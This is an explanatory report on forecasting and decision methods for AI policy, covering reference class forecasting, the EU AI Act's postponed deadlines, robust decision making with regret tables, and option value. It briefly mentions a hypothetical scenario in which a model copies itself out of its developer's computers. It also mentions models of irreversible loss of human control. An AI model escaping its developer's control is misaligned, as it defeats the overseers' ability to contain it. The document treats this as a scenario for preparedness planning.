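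4. **Judge how well such opinions predict results.** Suppose past opinions of this kind had a correlation of 0.4 with what happened, where 0 means they were useless and 1 means they were perfect.
5. **Move the estimate towards the class average.** The average project took 1.69 times as long as planned, which would be about 20 months. The team's opinion is about seven months earlier, and the official keeps 40% of that difference. The result is about 17 months.

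The team's special knowledge therefore brings the estimate forward by about three months but reduces the uncertainty only slightly. Under Kahneman and Tversky's assumptions, a correlation of 0.4 makes the range of likely dates about 8% narrower than the range for the whole class.

Choosing the class is the hardest step. A broad class has more projects but they are less alike, while a narrow one may contain only two or three. People can also leave out cases that don't suit them. Suppose two of the ten projects took longer than 24 months, and the team persuades the official to drop them because a strike and an election caused the delays. Then 24 months looks certain to be enough, even though the new office could also face a strike or an election.

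Unfinished projects are easy to miss. Suppose two more offices started at about the same time as the other ten, have already taken 2.5 times as long as planned, and are still not open. Then only eight of the 12 projects finished within twice their planned time, and the estimated chance of opening within 24 months falls from 80% to 67%.

Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure, and the experiment with the computer assignment only partly supports it. The students reported that they usually finished work about a day before the deadline, but they finished this assignment several days early, so a student who relied only on past experience would have been far too pessimistic. The procedure's fourth and fifth steps are meant to correct this kind of error, but they depend on a correlation that a ministry will often have to guess.

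### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its most detailed duties cover high-risk AI systems. Some are standalone systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification. Others are built into products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

To help companies comply, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards. A company that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission made the request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a later one.

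| Step | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | One adopted in July 2026, with the rest still in development in October |
| Duties for standalone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2026 |

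The first standard covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives its adoption date as 12 July 2026, but it had no legal effect until 14 October. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must check each standard against the Act before it can take legal effect. A planner who counted only the time needed to write the standards would have missed that step.

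The plan allowed 23 months for the whole set of standards, but after 41 months only one was ready. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, wrote that the delay did not surprise many of the people working on the standards. The causes Smith gives were all visible at the start: the complexity of the standards, the need for agreement within a very large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no existing international work covered.

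The EU postponed the duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, compliance was more burdensome than expected because standards were late and national authorities were set up slowly. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed over the products in Annex I. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties it postponed would have started.

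The new dates may also be optimistic. The original timetable gave companies 16 months between the completion of the standards and the first high-risk duties. For companies to have the same time before December 2027, CEN and CENELEC would have had to finish every standard by August 2026, but they had adopted only one. The EU must therefore give companies less time to prepare, let them comply without some of the standards, or postpone again.

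Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only given itself more time, because the law's requirements for high-risk systems are still excessive. Whether or not they are excessive, postponing the deadline doesn't make them simpler. An official whose project is running late should consider reducing the work as well as extending the deadline.

The rules that didn't have to wait for standards took effect on time. The Act's first bans applied from February 2025 as planned, and its duties for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, followed in August 2025. The Commission had not requested standards for those models by October 2026, and refers companies to a code of practice instead. Following the code doesn't give companies the same legal presumption of compliance that following standards would. The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that make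 sexual images of people without their consent, and that ban took effect less than five months after the EU adopted it.

### When AI is early and the rule is late

AI has advanced faster than most recent forecasts predicted, and most large projects take longer than planned. Either error alone may do little harm if the plan allows some extra time, but the two together can leave people unprotected for years.

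Suppose, as before, that forecasters expect AI to reach a dangerous level of hacking skill in four years, and a government plans to have a licensing system ready in two. The plan appears to leave two years to spare.

| | Licensing takes 24 months, as planned | Licensing takes 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the danger level in 48 months, as forecast | Ready 24 months early | Ready just in time |
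| AI reaches it in 24 months | Ready just in time | Ready 24 months late |

Smaller errors can also use up the two-year margin. If AI advances at 1.3 times the expected pace, it reaches the danger level in about 37 months. Licensing also takes about 37 months if it overruns by the median amount in the invented reference class. Someone who checked each estimate separately might call both errors modest and not notice that together they leave no margin.

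Errors in predicting when a danger will arrive and when a rule will take effect may also be linked. Rapid AI progress could bring the danger forward and also delay the rule, because the people writing it would have more to revise. The EU's 16-month postponement is long by the standards of AI. In that time, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about fivefold if it doubled every seven months, and 16-fold if it doubled every four months.

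Delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems can also have effects that outlast the delay. A company that puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the duties start can keep selling that type without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. If companies launched ten new types in Europe each month, a 16-month postponement would exempt up to 160 types that the original date would have covered, and some could stay on sale for years.

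Two limits reduce the effect of this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Companies also redesign AI products often, which may bring many exempt types under the law, depending on what regulators count as a significant change.

### Dates that nobody believes

Reference class forecasting helps planners who are sincerely too optimistic, but some planners may know that a date is too early and announce it anyway to win approval or money. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, calls this strategic misrepresentation and argues that it explains many overruns that people attribute to honest error. Buehler and colleagues accept that it happens. Their examples of late projects include the Sydney Opera House. In 1957 its planners expected it to open in early 1963 at a cost of $7 million, but a smaller version opened in 1973 and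 cost $102 million. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the planners believed their own estimate.

The experiments show that people can be too optimistic without intending to mislead. In the second student study, Buehler and colleagues told some participants that their predictions would be compared with the results, and those students were just as optimistic as the others. Students had little to gain from predicting an early date, but a minister who admits that a licensing office will take two years may lose the vote to create it.

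If many people working on the AI Act's standards expected them to be late, the official date did not reflect their expectations. The people who set the date may have had political reasons for choosing it, or they may just not have asked the people who would do the work. The evidence described here does not show deliberate deception.

An official can often tell whether an optimistic timetable is honest by asking each team member, privately and anonymously, when the project will finish. If the ministry has announced 12 months and the private estimates are also about 12, the optimism is probably honest, and data from past projects may change people's minds. If the private estimates average 20 months, more data will not help, because the team already knows the date is wrong. The official should then have an independent body publish its own estimate.

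*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* finds that paying people for accurate predictions reduces the planning fallacy, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. A ministry that promotes managers for promising early dates should expect managers to promise early dates more often.

### Whether tight deadlines are useful

An early deadline can also speed up the work. In the study with the computer assignment, students took an average of 4.3 days to finish a one-hour task when they had a one-week deadline, and 9.1 days when they had two weeks. If the EU had allowed five years for its standards, the first one might have taken even longer.

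The standards bodies sped up under pressure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets them skip the final formal vote on a standard if its public consultation goes well. They adopted the first standard three weeks before the high-risk duties were originally due to apply. Nobody can tell how long it would have taken without that date, but they introduced the measure in response to demand for standards that would support the Act.

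When the standards bodies skip the vote, they save time but leave the consultation comments for the next version, so the first version may contain faults that people have already pointed out. The students' assignment was also much easier to speed up, since each student could finish it alone in an hour. A standards committee needs hundreds of experts to agree, and a deadline doesn't reduce the number of disagreements.

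A missed deadline may also weaken the next one. Companies that spent money to be ready by August 2026 got no advantage over companies that waited, so more of them may wait in 2027.

Officials can keep the benefit of a tight deadline by setting it separately from the forecast. The team works towards 12 months, while ministers plan around 19 or 24. Replacing the 12-month target with a 24-month one would be a mistake. The ten offices in the invented reference class took as long as they did while working to shorter targets, so a team given 24 months might take longer than they did.

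### A timetable with two dates

A useful timetable for the licensing office would give the target, the forecast and the evidence behind the forecast: "We aim to open in 12 months. Five of ten similar offices took more than 1.5 times as long as planned, so we expect to open in about 19 months. There is a one-in-five chance we will need more than 24." It should also list the steps that other bodies control, such as the Commission's check of each EU standard, since the team can't speed those up by working harder.

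Any temporary protection must then last until the later date. In the licensing example, the halting power runs for two years unless Congress renews it. Under the 12-month plan, that seems a year longer than necessary. Under the reference class forecast, there is a one-in-five chance that the power would expire before the licensing office opened. The official should therefore ask Congress for a longer term at the start or plan for the renewal vote well before the two years are up.

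## Comparing options when the forecast may be wrong

A licensing office may open a year late, and dangerous models may arrive two years early. An official can try to improve both forecasts, or look for a policy that would do acceptably well even if they were wrong. Robust decision making is a method for finding such policies. According to Lempert, RAND uses it to help officials plan water supplies, energy systems and coastal protection. Researchers have proposed it for frontier AI but have made very few attempts to apply it there.

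### From climate policy to a general method

The method grew out of arguments about climate change. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol committed the United States to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7% below their 1990 level by 2008–2012. Some analysts calculated that this could cost up to 3% of GDP, and others that it could slightly raise GDP. Lempert and Schlesinger (2000) observed in *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change* that these estimates differed largely because they rested on different, plausible assumptions about things like fuel prices and new technology. This was one of the easier climate forecasts, since it covered only a little more than ten years.

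Analysts usually deal with such disagreements by giving each set of assumptions a probability and choosing the policy with the best average result. Lempert and Schlesinger argued that people with a stake in the decision will favour the probabilities that support their own policy, so comparing averages won't settle the argument. They also argued that a policy chosen for its average can fail badly if something unlikely happens.

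They proposed starting from the policies instead of the probabilities. Analysts use a computer to test each policy in many plausible futures, then look for policies that do reasonably well in almost all of them. If credible probabilities exist, analysts can add them afterwards. Steven Bankes, whose work they built on, called this exploratory modelling. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) contrasts it with consolidative modelling, in which experts combine what they know into one model that stands in for the real system. The reactor safety study was closer to a consolidative model, since officials used it as a source of risk estimates.

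In outline, robust decision making has four steps:

1. List the policies, including some that can change as evidence arrives.
2. Calculate how each policy would do in many different futures.
3. Find the futures in which each policy fails, and what those futures have in common.
4. Revise the policies to prevent the worst failures, and test them again.

### Three AI policies in three futures

Suppose an official is comparing three policies for frontier AI:

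- A light rule, designed for steady progress, requires developers to report test results but doesn't let the government block a release.
- A strict regime requires a licence for every frontier model from the start.
- Staged powers begin with reporting, and add a halting power and then licensing if models pass specified tests.

The table gives each policy's net benefit (gains minus losses) in invented units. Higher numbers are better, unlike in the earlier licensing table. The last column gives each policy's largest regret across the three futures.

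| Policy | Slow AI progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rule | 70 | 100 | -80 | 170 |
| Strict regime | 0 | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| Staged powers | 60 | 80 | 60 | 30 |

The light rule has its largest regret when progress is fast, where it scores -80 and the strict regime scores 90. The strict regime does worst when progress is slow, because it restricts models that turn out to be fairly harmless. Staged powers score within 30 units of the best policy in every future, though they are never the best themselves.

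Suppose a forecasting team gives slow progress a 20% chance, steady progress 70% and fast progress 10%. The light rule then averages 76 (0.2 × 70 + 0.7 × 100 − 0.1 × 80), staged powers 74 and the strict regime 44. An official who follows predict-then-act therefore chooses the light rule over staged powers, the robust option, because of a two-point lead.

A real analysis would use thousands of futures instead of three. Suppose analysts test the light rule in 2,000 futures that vary the speed of progress, the availability of model weights and the number of attackers. The rule does more harm than good in 400 of them, and 360 of those have both fast progress and freely available weights. Only 500 of the 2,000 futures have that combination, so the rule fails in 72% of those futures and in fewer than 3% of the other 1,500. The official now has a specific danger to investigate, whereas "AI might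 progress quickly" was too vague to act on.

In the fourth step, the official tries to improve the options. Staged powers score 30 units lower than the strict regime when progress is fast, perhaps because the government needs months to hire licensing staff after a model passes the test. Hiring some of them in advance might lower the policy's score by 5 units in every future but add 25 when progress is fast. The scores would then be 55, 75 and 80. The policy's largest regret would fall from 30 to 25, but its average at the forecast odds would fall from 74 to 71.5. Hiring early raises the average only if the chance of fast progress is above 20%.

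### What robustness costs

The choice between the light rule and staged powers depends on the chance of fast progress. In the next table, that chance varies, the chance of slow progress stays at 20%, and steady progress makes up the rest.

| Chance of fast progress | Light rule | Strict regime | Staged powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85 | 42 | 75 |
| 10% | 76 | 44 | 74 |
| 20% | 58 | 48 | 72 |
| 50% | 4 | 60 | 66 |

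The light rule is the best option if the chance of fast progress is below 11.25%, and staged powers are best from there up to 60%. The forecast of 10% is just below the first threshold. If events the team forecasts at 10% happen 15% of the time, its forecast would lead the official to choose the wrong policy, and this error would be hard to detect from a short record.

But if the chance of fast progress is 5%, an official who chooses staged powers gives up an average of 10 units in exchange for robustness, much like paying an insurance premium. If the official has good evidence for the 5% figure, such as a long record of accurate forecasts on similar questions, the light rule may be the better choice. An official who still picks staged powers is either acting as if fast progress were more than 11.25% likely or putting extra weight on avoiding the worst result. Either can be reasonable, but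 the official should say which it is.

People who disagree about AI can use the same figures to settle on a policy. Suppose a technology company thinks fast progress is 5% likely and a campaign group thinks it is 50% likely. The company would expect to lose 10 units by accepting staged powers instead of the light rule, while the campaign group would expect to lose 62 units by accepting the light rule instead of staged powers. Staged powers are therefore the easier compromise, and both sides can see this without changing their forecasts.

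Lempert and Schlesinger reported a similar pattern for climate policy. In earlier work with Bankes, they had compared doing little, holding emissions near their 1990 level, and a simple adaptive strategy that began with moderate cuts and could switch to deeper ones if damage rose or cuts became cheap enough. On average, the adaptive strategy did significantly better than either fixed policy unless predictions were about 95% accurate.

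That result is weaker than it sounds, because a policy that can change has an obvious advantage over two that can't. Lempert and Schlesinger anticipated the objection that governments revise their policies anyway, and replied that analysts should then study how to manage the revisions instead of recalculating the best fixed policy every few years. They also cited follow-up work in which adaptive strategies usually remained robust even when natural swings in the climate hid the underlying trend.

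They also found that some parts of a policy depend on the forecast much more than others. The right size for the first emissions cuts depended heavily on what people expected, while the right response to new technology depended on those expectations least. Governments were therefore negotiating over the part of the policy that was hardest to agree on. In AI policy, the equivalent might be to argue for years about licensing while neglecting to hire people who can test models, a step both the company and the campaign group might support.

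### When a more accurate forecast leads to a worse decision

Better forecasts do not always lead to better decisions. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) showed this with simulated fisheries. In one simulation, a manager wanted to conserve cormorants while catching striped bass and herring, and had to set the level of fishing at the start. One model forecast the numbers of bass and cormorants accurately for years ahead. A cruder model forecast far too many bass and too few cormorants.

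Managing by the accurate model achieved only 38% of the best possible result, while managing by the cruder one achieved nearly all of it. A manager using the accurate model would not have noticed anything wrong, because the model predicted the decline that following it caused.

A second simulation, with a single species, shows how this can happen. The best long-term policy is roughly to keep the fish population at the size where it grows fastest. Suppose that size is 60,000 fish. A crude model might be wrong about the growth rate at every size but correctly put peak growth at 60,000. Another model might be nearly right about the growth rate at most sizes but put peak growth at 40,000. That model makes better forecasts, but a manager who trusts it will fish the population down to 40,000 and keep it there.

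Learning from experience made the manager's decisions worse. Boettiger started the manager off 99% sure of the model that gave the better advice. After comparing forecasts with a year's results, the manager became almost certain of the more accurate model and began to overfish. Boettiger found that the loss from learning was 58% with two models to choose from and 32% with 42.

The same thing can happen in the AI example. Suppose the true chance of fast progress is 20%, and one team forecasts 10% while another forecasts 40%. The 10% forecast is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score, 0.17 against 0.20. But the official chooses staged powers if the forecast is above 11.25% and the light rule if it is below. The more accurate forecast therefore leads to the light rule, which averages 58, while the less accurate one leads to staged powers, which average 72.

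If the chance of fast progress is 20%, then four times out of five it won't happen, and a team that said 10% will look right. An official who chooses forecasters only by their scores may never discover that the team's forecast was too low.

The crude fishery model's success doesn't justify using bad forecasts. Nobody could have known in advance that it gave good advice, and a bad forecast can just as easily lead to the wrong decision. Boettiger also acknowledges that the examples can't show how common the trap is. But they are reason enough for an official to ask how accurate a forecast is near the point where the decision changes.

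Boettiger suggests considering a wider set of models and sometimes trying an action that none of them recommends. A fishery manager could cut the catch for a few years and see whether the fish population recovers by more than the model predicts. Similarly, an AI regulator could thoroughly test a few AI models that its forecasters consider safe. Changing the goal from the best average outcome to the smallest regret doesn't help by itself, because someone who still picks forecasting models only by their past accuracy will calculate the regrets from the wrong model.

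### Proposals to use these methods for frontier AI

Several publications from 2026 recommend robust methods for AI policy. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm and neglect what happens if prevention fails. Mengesha wants governments and companies to test their strategies across hundreds of plausible futures, and proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a response plan.

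In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a model copies itself out of its developer's computers but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. The registry's staff might find that a power company's plan relies on a cloud provider to shut down the copies, but the provider's plan doesn't include that step. They could then fix the gap before an emergency.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) sets out a framework for ministries, courts and regulators that should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates. Agencies would classify each use of AI by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and how easily they could reverse an error. They would review their rules every three or six months.

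In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also advise officials to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, instead of choosing the best policy for a single estimate. They separate policies that are useful whenever very capable AI arrives from those that make sense only if it arrives at a particular time. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international cooperation. Strict near-term safety requirements belong to the second group because they make sense only if very capable AI arrives soon.

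Sarma and colleagues still think better forecasts can help officials decide what to watch and when to reconsider a policy. But they say many of the preparations they recommend will not be ready in time if some of the shortest timelines are right. Policies that work in every scenario except the fastest are not robust against the danger that worries many officials most.

None of these three works tests its recommendations in simulated futures, and Xavier says the framework has had no empirical test. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that researchers have done comparatively little to apply even long-established risk management methods to frontier AI.

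### What researchers have actually run

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes an early attempt to use generative AI to simulate the effects of AI policies on a scale that would otherwise be too expensive.

The clearest calculation of regret is in the economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). It models one AI company that, during a period of rapid progress, divides its computing power between research that makes models more capable, safety research, and serving customers. A regulator wants to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, but can't reduce service to customers by more than a fixed amount or delay any advance by more than 12 months.

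The regulator must choose a rule for dividing computing power before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tested 11,804 possible rules under 13 assumptions about safety research. A rule's regret under each assumption is how much higher the chance of catastrophe is than under the best rule for that assumption. Gan chose the rule whose largest regret was smallest. In the main case, that rule gives 50% of computing power to capability research, 14.5% to safety and the rest to customers. Without regulation, safety gets 5%.

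| Assumption about safety research | Chance of catastrophe without the rule | Chance with the rule | Regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0 |
| Also makes models more capable | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |
| Also makes models more capable, and benefits more as total computing power grows | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 |
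| Baseline, but the danger continues after the period ends | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0 |

The regulator should try to learn whether safety research also makes models more capable, because knowing this would cut the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero. If it does, extra safety work delays progress less and costs customers less, so the regulator could require more of it. Learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce the largest regret, since the same rule is close to best either way.

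A rule can have zero regret and still leave the public in danger. If the danger continues after the period of rapid progress, the chosen rule leaves a 99.3% chance of catastrophe. Its regret is still zero because no other rule within the regulator's limits does better. Gan warns, "Robustness within this set does not mean low risk." An official who sees only the regrets might think the problem is solved, when the right conclusion is that the limits on the regulator are too tight.

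The percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and found that starting from 25% did not change the main conclusions about who should give up computing power. The model has one company and represents competition only as a fixed limit on delay. All 13 assumptions share one account of how danger grows with capability, so an error in that account would affect every row.

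Sometimes no robust option exists, as Lempert and Schlesinger acknowledged. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than 12 months. Without new safety knowledge, the most advanced model in this scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety, so the whole job takes about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so with the 12 months of delay it can last at most 30.

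If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the work cannot finish within 30 months and no policy can keep both promises. The actual threshold is higher than 57%, because the company must also use some of its computing power for development. A government that can't rule out productivity that low would have to loosen one of its promises, and running more simulations wouldn't change that.

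### Who chooses the futures and the options

Robust methods can fairly be criticised for making the forecaster's judgement harder to see. Someone must still decide which futures to include, and that choice can determine the result. If the invented table had no fast-progress column, the light rule would be best in every remaining future and have no regret. An analyst who leaves out fast progress in effect gives it a probability of zero without saying so.

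The result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose a colleague adds a complete pause on frontier development, which scores -50 if progress is slow, 0 if it is steady and 160 if it is fast. Its largest regret is 120, so nobody would choose it by this measure. But it raises the best score for fast progress from 90 to 160, which raises every other policy's regret in that scenario. The largest regret of staged powers rises from 30 to 100, while that of the strict regime stays at 70. The strict regime now looks best, although nothing about it or staged powers has changed.

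Averages don't have this flaw, since adding the pause leaves every other policy's average the same. An official should therefore not rely on largest regret alone. Showing the whole table, with the probabilities at which the best choice changes, lets a minister notice when one column or one unpopular option decides the result.

### Whether a wide range of futures favours caution

Another objection is that a wide enough range of futures will always justify strict rules. Suppose an analyst adds a future with extremely fast progress, in which the light rule scores -300, staged powers -50 and the strict regime 60. The maximum regret of staged powers rises to 110, so the strict regime now has the smallest maximum regret. The result is the same whether this future has one chance in 100 or one in a million, because the analyst never has to say how likely it is.

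Sarma and colleagues describe a similar danger in the argument that being unprepared for AI would be worse than being overprepared. They warn that, taken to extremes, this argument can justify almost any spending on precautions. They add that the harm of premature regulation is easy to underestimate because it is spread thinly and often comes later. Rules may favour large companies over start-ups or stop researchers from beginning useful projects, and nobody can count the inventions this prevents.

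If the light rule's benefits under steady progress in the example were 130 instead of 100, it would remain better than staged powers until the chance of fast progress reached about 22%, almost double the earlier figure. An official who carefully estimates the harm from an AI disaster should put the same effort into estimating what a strict rule would prevent people from doing.

But a wide range of futures favours caution only if the extra futures are dangerous. Instead of extremely fast progress, the analyst could add a future in which early access to AI brings large medical benefits. Suppose the light rule scores 300 in that future, staged powers 120 and the strict regime 0. The light rule would then have the lowest maximum regret, at 170 compared with 180 for staged powers. GO-Science's 2023 scenarios left out largely benign futures, which would have pushed this kind of comparison towards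 strict rules.

Probabilities can limit the influence of extreme futures in both directions, because each future affects a policy's average regret only in proportion to the probability someone is willing to give it. Lempert and Schlesinger still used probabilities, but measured average regret under many different sets of them. In the example, as the chance of fast progress rises from 5% to 50%, the average regret of staged powers rises only from 18.5 to 23, while that of the light rule rises from 8.5 to 85. The official needs only a range of reasonable probabilities, which is easier to defend than a single estimate.

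### False confidence in a robust policy

Robust methods can also make officials overconfident. Testing 11,804 rules sounds more rigorous than guessing, and a minister may not ask what assumptions all the tests shared. If all the tests were run on the assumption that companies obey halting orders, the results are no evidence that they would, just as a policy game's outcome is no evidence for the umpire's rulings that shaped it.

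The score for staged powers depends on a similar assumption. They score 60 under fast progress only if the government notices the danger and uses its powers in time. If delays reduced that score below 20, their largest regret would exceed the strict regime's, and they would no longer be the most robust of the three policies. More simulations of AI progress would not reveal this problem, because it depends on how quickly the government acts.

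Mengesha acknowledges that the proposed registry could have the same effect. Its scenarios might be too narrow, organisations might file plans they cannot carry out, and participants might treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation. A public authority could reduce these risks by running unannounced drills and comparing organisations' responses with their filed plans.

There is little evidence on how robust decision making affects officials' confidence in AI policy. People in the fishery experiment chose robust strategies more often when they saw scenarios, but it did not follow a real policy to its outcome. RAND's experience with water and coastal planning is useful, though engineers understand how a reservoir fills much better than anyone understands how AI will progress.

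Before recommending a policy as robust, the official should ask a separate team to describe a plausible future in which the policy fails. In the example, the team might describe a future in which a court suspends the halting power for a year just as AI progress speeds up. The official can then decide whether to change the policy or accept the risk. If the team can't find such a future, it has probably searched too narrowly.

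## Deciding when to keep a choice reversible

Almost every policy fails in some plausible future, so an official also needs to know whether the government could undo it. Keeping a choice reversible usually means acting later or doing less, and either can have serious drawbacks. In the 1970s economists worked out how to calculate when the value of flexibility outweighs them.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a government should develop an area of wilderness if nobody yet knows how much preserving it is worth. A government that preserves the land can still build on it later, but one that builds can't bring the wilderness back. If people will learn more about the land's value over time, preserving it has an extra value that a simple comparison of average gains and losses leaves out.

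Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), which discusses a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Officials who follow predict-then-act can make the same mistake.

Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice reversible quasi-option value, or option value for short. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is hard to undo, and the decision-maker has a chance to learn more.

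### A testing centre that may be the wrong kind

Suppose a government is considering a national centre for testing AI models that run only on their developers' servers. A forecast predicts that the most dangerous models will run this way. If the forecast is right, the government gains a net 100 units by building the centre now. If it is wrong because equally capable models are free to download, the centre will have the wrong equipment and staff, and the government will permanently lose 100 units.

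If the government waits a year, it will find out which is true. It can then build the centre a year late, for a benefit of 80, or build nothing, for a result of 0.

If p is the chance that the forecast is right, building now averages 200p − 100 and waiting averages 80p, so the government does better by building now only if p is above about 83%. The threshold is high because waiting gives up 20 units if the forecast is right but saves 100 if it is wrong. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the same rule for companies, which should invest only when deferring a project would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

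An adviser who is 90% sure of the forecast expects 80 units from building now and 72 from waiting, and so recommends building. If the adviser is like the officials in Friedman's survey, who were right 58% of the time when they said 90%, building now averages 16 units and waiting averages 46.4. The adviser's overconfidence then loses the government about 30 units on average.

Underconfidence can also be harmful, although less so here. An adviser who says 75% when the true chance is 90% would recommend waiting, which averages 72 units, compared with 80 for acting immediately.

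Most of the value of waiting comes from what the government learns. At 58%, a year's delay without new information is worth 4.4 units, because the government would face the same odds and a smaller possible gain. Learning the answer raises the value of the delay to 46.4 units, so the option value is 42. An official who left out learning would compare 4.4 units for waiting with 16 for building now and build immediately, which is the error Henry described.

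At 58%, waiting a year is better than building now only if the year has more than about a 28% chance of settling the question. An official who proposes to wait for evidence should be able to name the test or event that will provide it.

### When delay costs more

Suppose instead that dangerous models may arrive within the year, so a centre that opens late brings only 20 units instead of 80, with the other numbers unchanged. Building now is better if the forecast is more than about 56% likely to be right. The same overconfident adviser recommends building and is now correct, because building averages 16 units and waiting averages 11.6. The adviser's confidence is as unjustified as before, but it no longer causes a bad decision.

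The government could also make the commitment easier to undo, for example by renting the building or choosing equipment that other laboratories would buy. The table shows how sure the government needs to be before building now.

| Loss if the forecast is wrong | Needed confidence if a year's delay gives up 20 units | Needed confidence if it gives up 80 units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 56% |
| 50 | 71% | 38% |
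| 20 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 6% |

Committing is worthwhile only if the probability that the forecast is right exceeds the loss from a wrong forecast divided by the sum of that loss and the benefit given up by waiting. If waiting gives up 20 units, that threshold is about 71% for a commitment that could lose 50 units and 50% for one that could lose 20. A forecast that is right 58% of the time therefore justifies only the second. Making the centre easier to convert reduces the possible loss, so it may be a quicker way to justify committing than improving the forecast.

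### Learning that comes only from acting

The example assumes that the government learns simply by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption, since in their model information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Some information about AI does arrive this way, such as other countries' experience. But a government may have to send inspectors to ask developers for records before it discovers that the inspectors can't get useful ones.

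Suppose the government could start with a small team that tests one company's models. If the forecast is right, the team does useful work in the first year, and the total benefit is 95 units. If the forecast is wrong, the government loses 15. With a 58% chance that the forecast is right, starting small averages 48.8 units, compared with 46.4 for waiting and 16 for building the whole centre. If the government can learn only by testing, waiting averages only 4.4, so the advantage of starting small is much larger.

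*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some standard results about option value need changing when decision-makers can choose how much to develop instead of all or nothing. Most AI policies allow partial steps. An official choosing between "act now" and "wait" should first check whether anyone has designed a smaller version of the policy.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) mathematically model a company deciding how widely to develop or deploy a technology that may prove beneficial or harmful. The company can learn by expanding or by letting time pass, but it can't reverse an expansion. It also cares less than society does about harms, or gains more from success, so it tends to expand too quickly.

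Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can expand in each period. The regulator sets each cap based on what people have learned so far. For example, a regulator might let a company offer a new kind of AI agent to 100,000 customers in the first three months, then raise the cap if the agents cause few problems.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly what it wants. If the company goes slower than the cap, society does at least as well, because the company keeps the chance to stop if bad news arrives. The policy is also the only one with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

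The model is useful for thinking about AI, but it makes the regulator's job look easier than it is. In the model, the cap adjusts as soon as information arrives, and the company can't evade it. A real government might need a year to change the cap, and in the meantime the company would face a rule that no longer fits the evidence. Expansion may also be a poor measure of danger, since an AI model with only 500 users could cause great harm if one of them publishes its weights.

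### The evidence dilemma

Governments often have to choose an AI policy before they have good evidence of the danger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the evidence dilemma in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could "make mitigation impossible".

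Option value helps explain why the dilemma is difficult. In the wilderness example, the government can safely wait because the land will still be there next year, but in AI policy both waiting and acting can close off choices. The OECD's guidance notes that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as the loss of what it protects.

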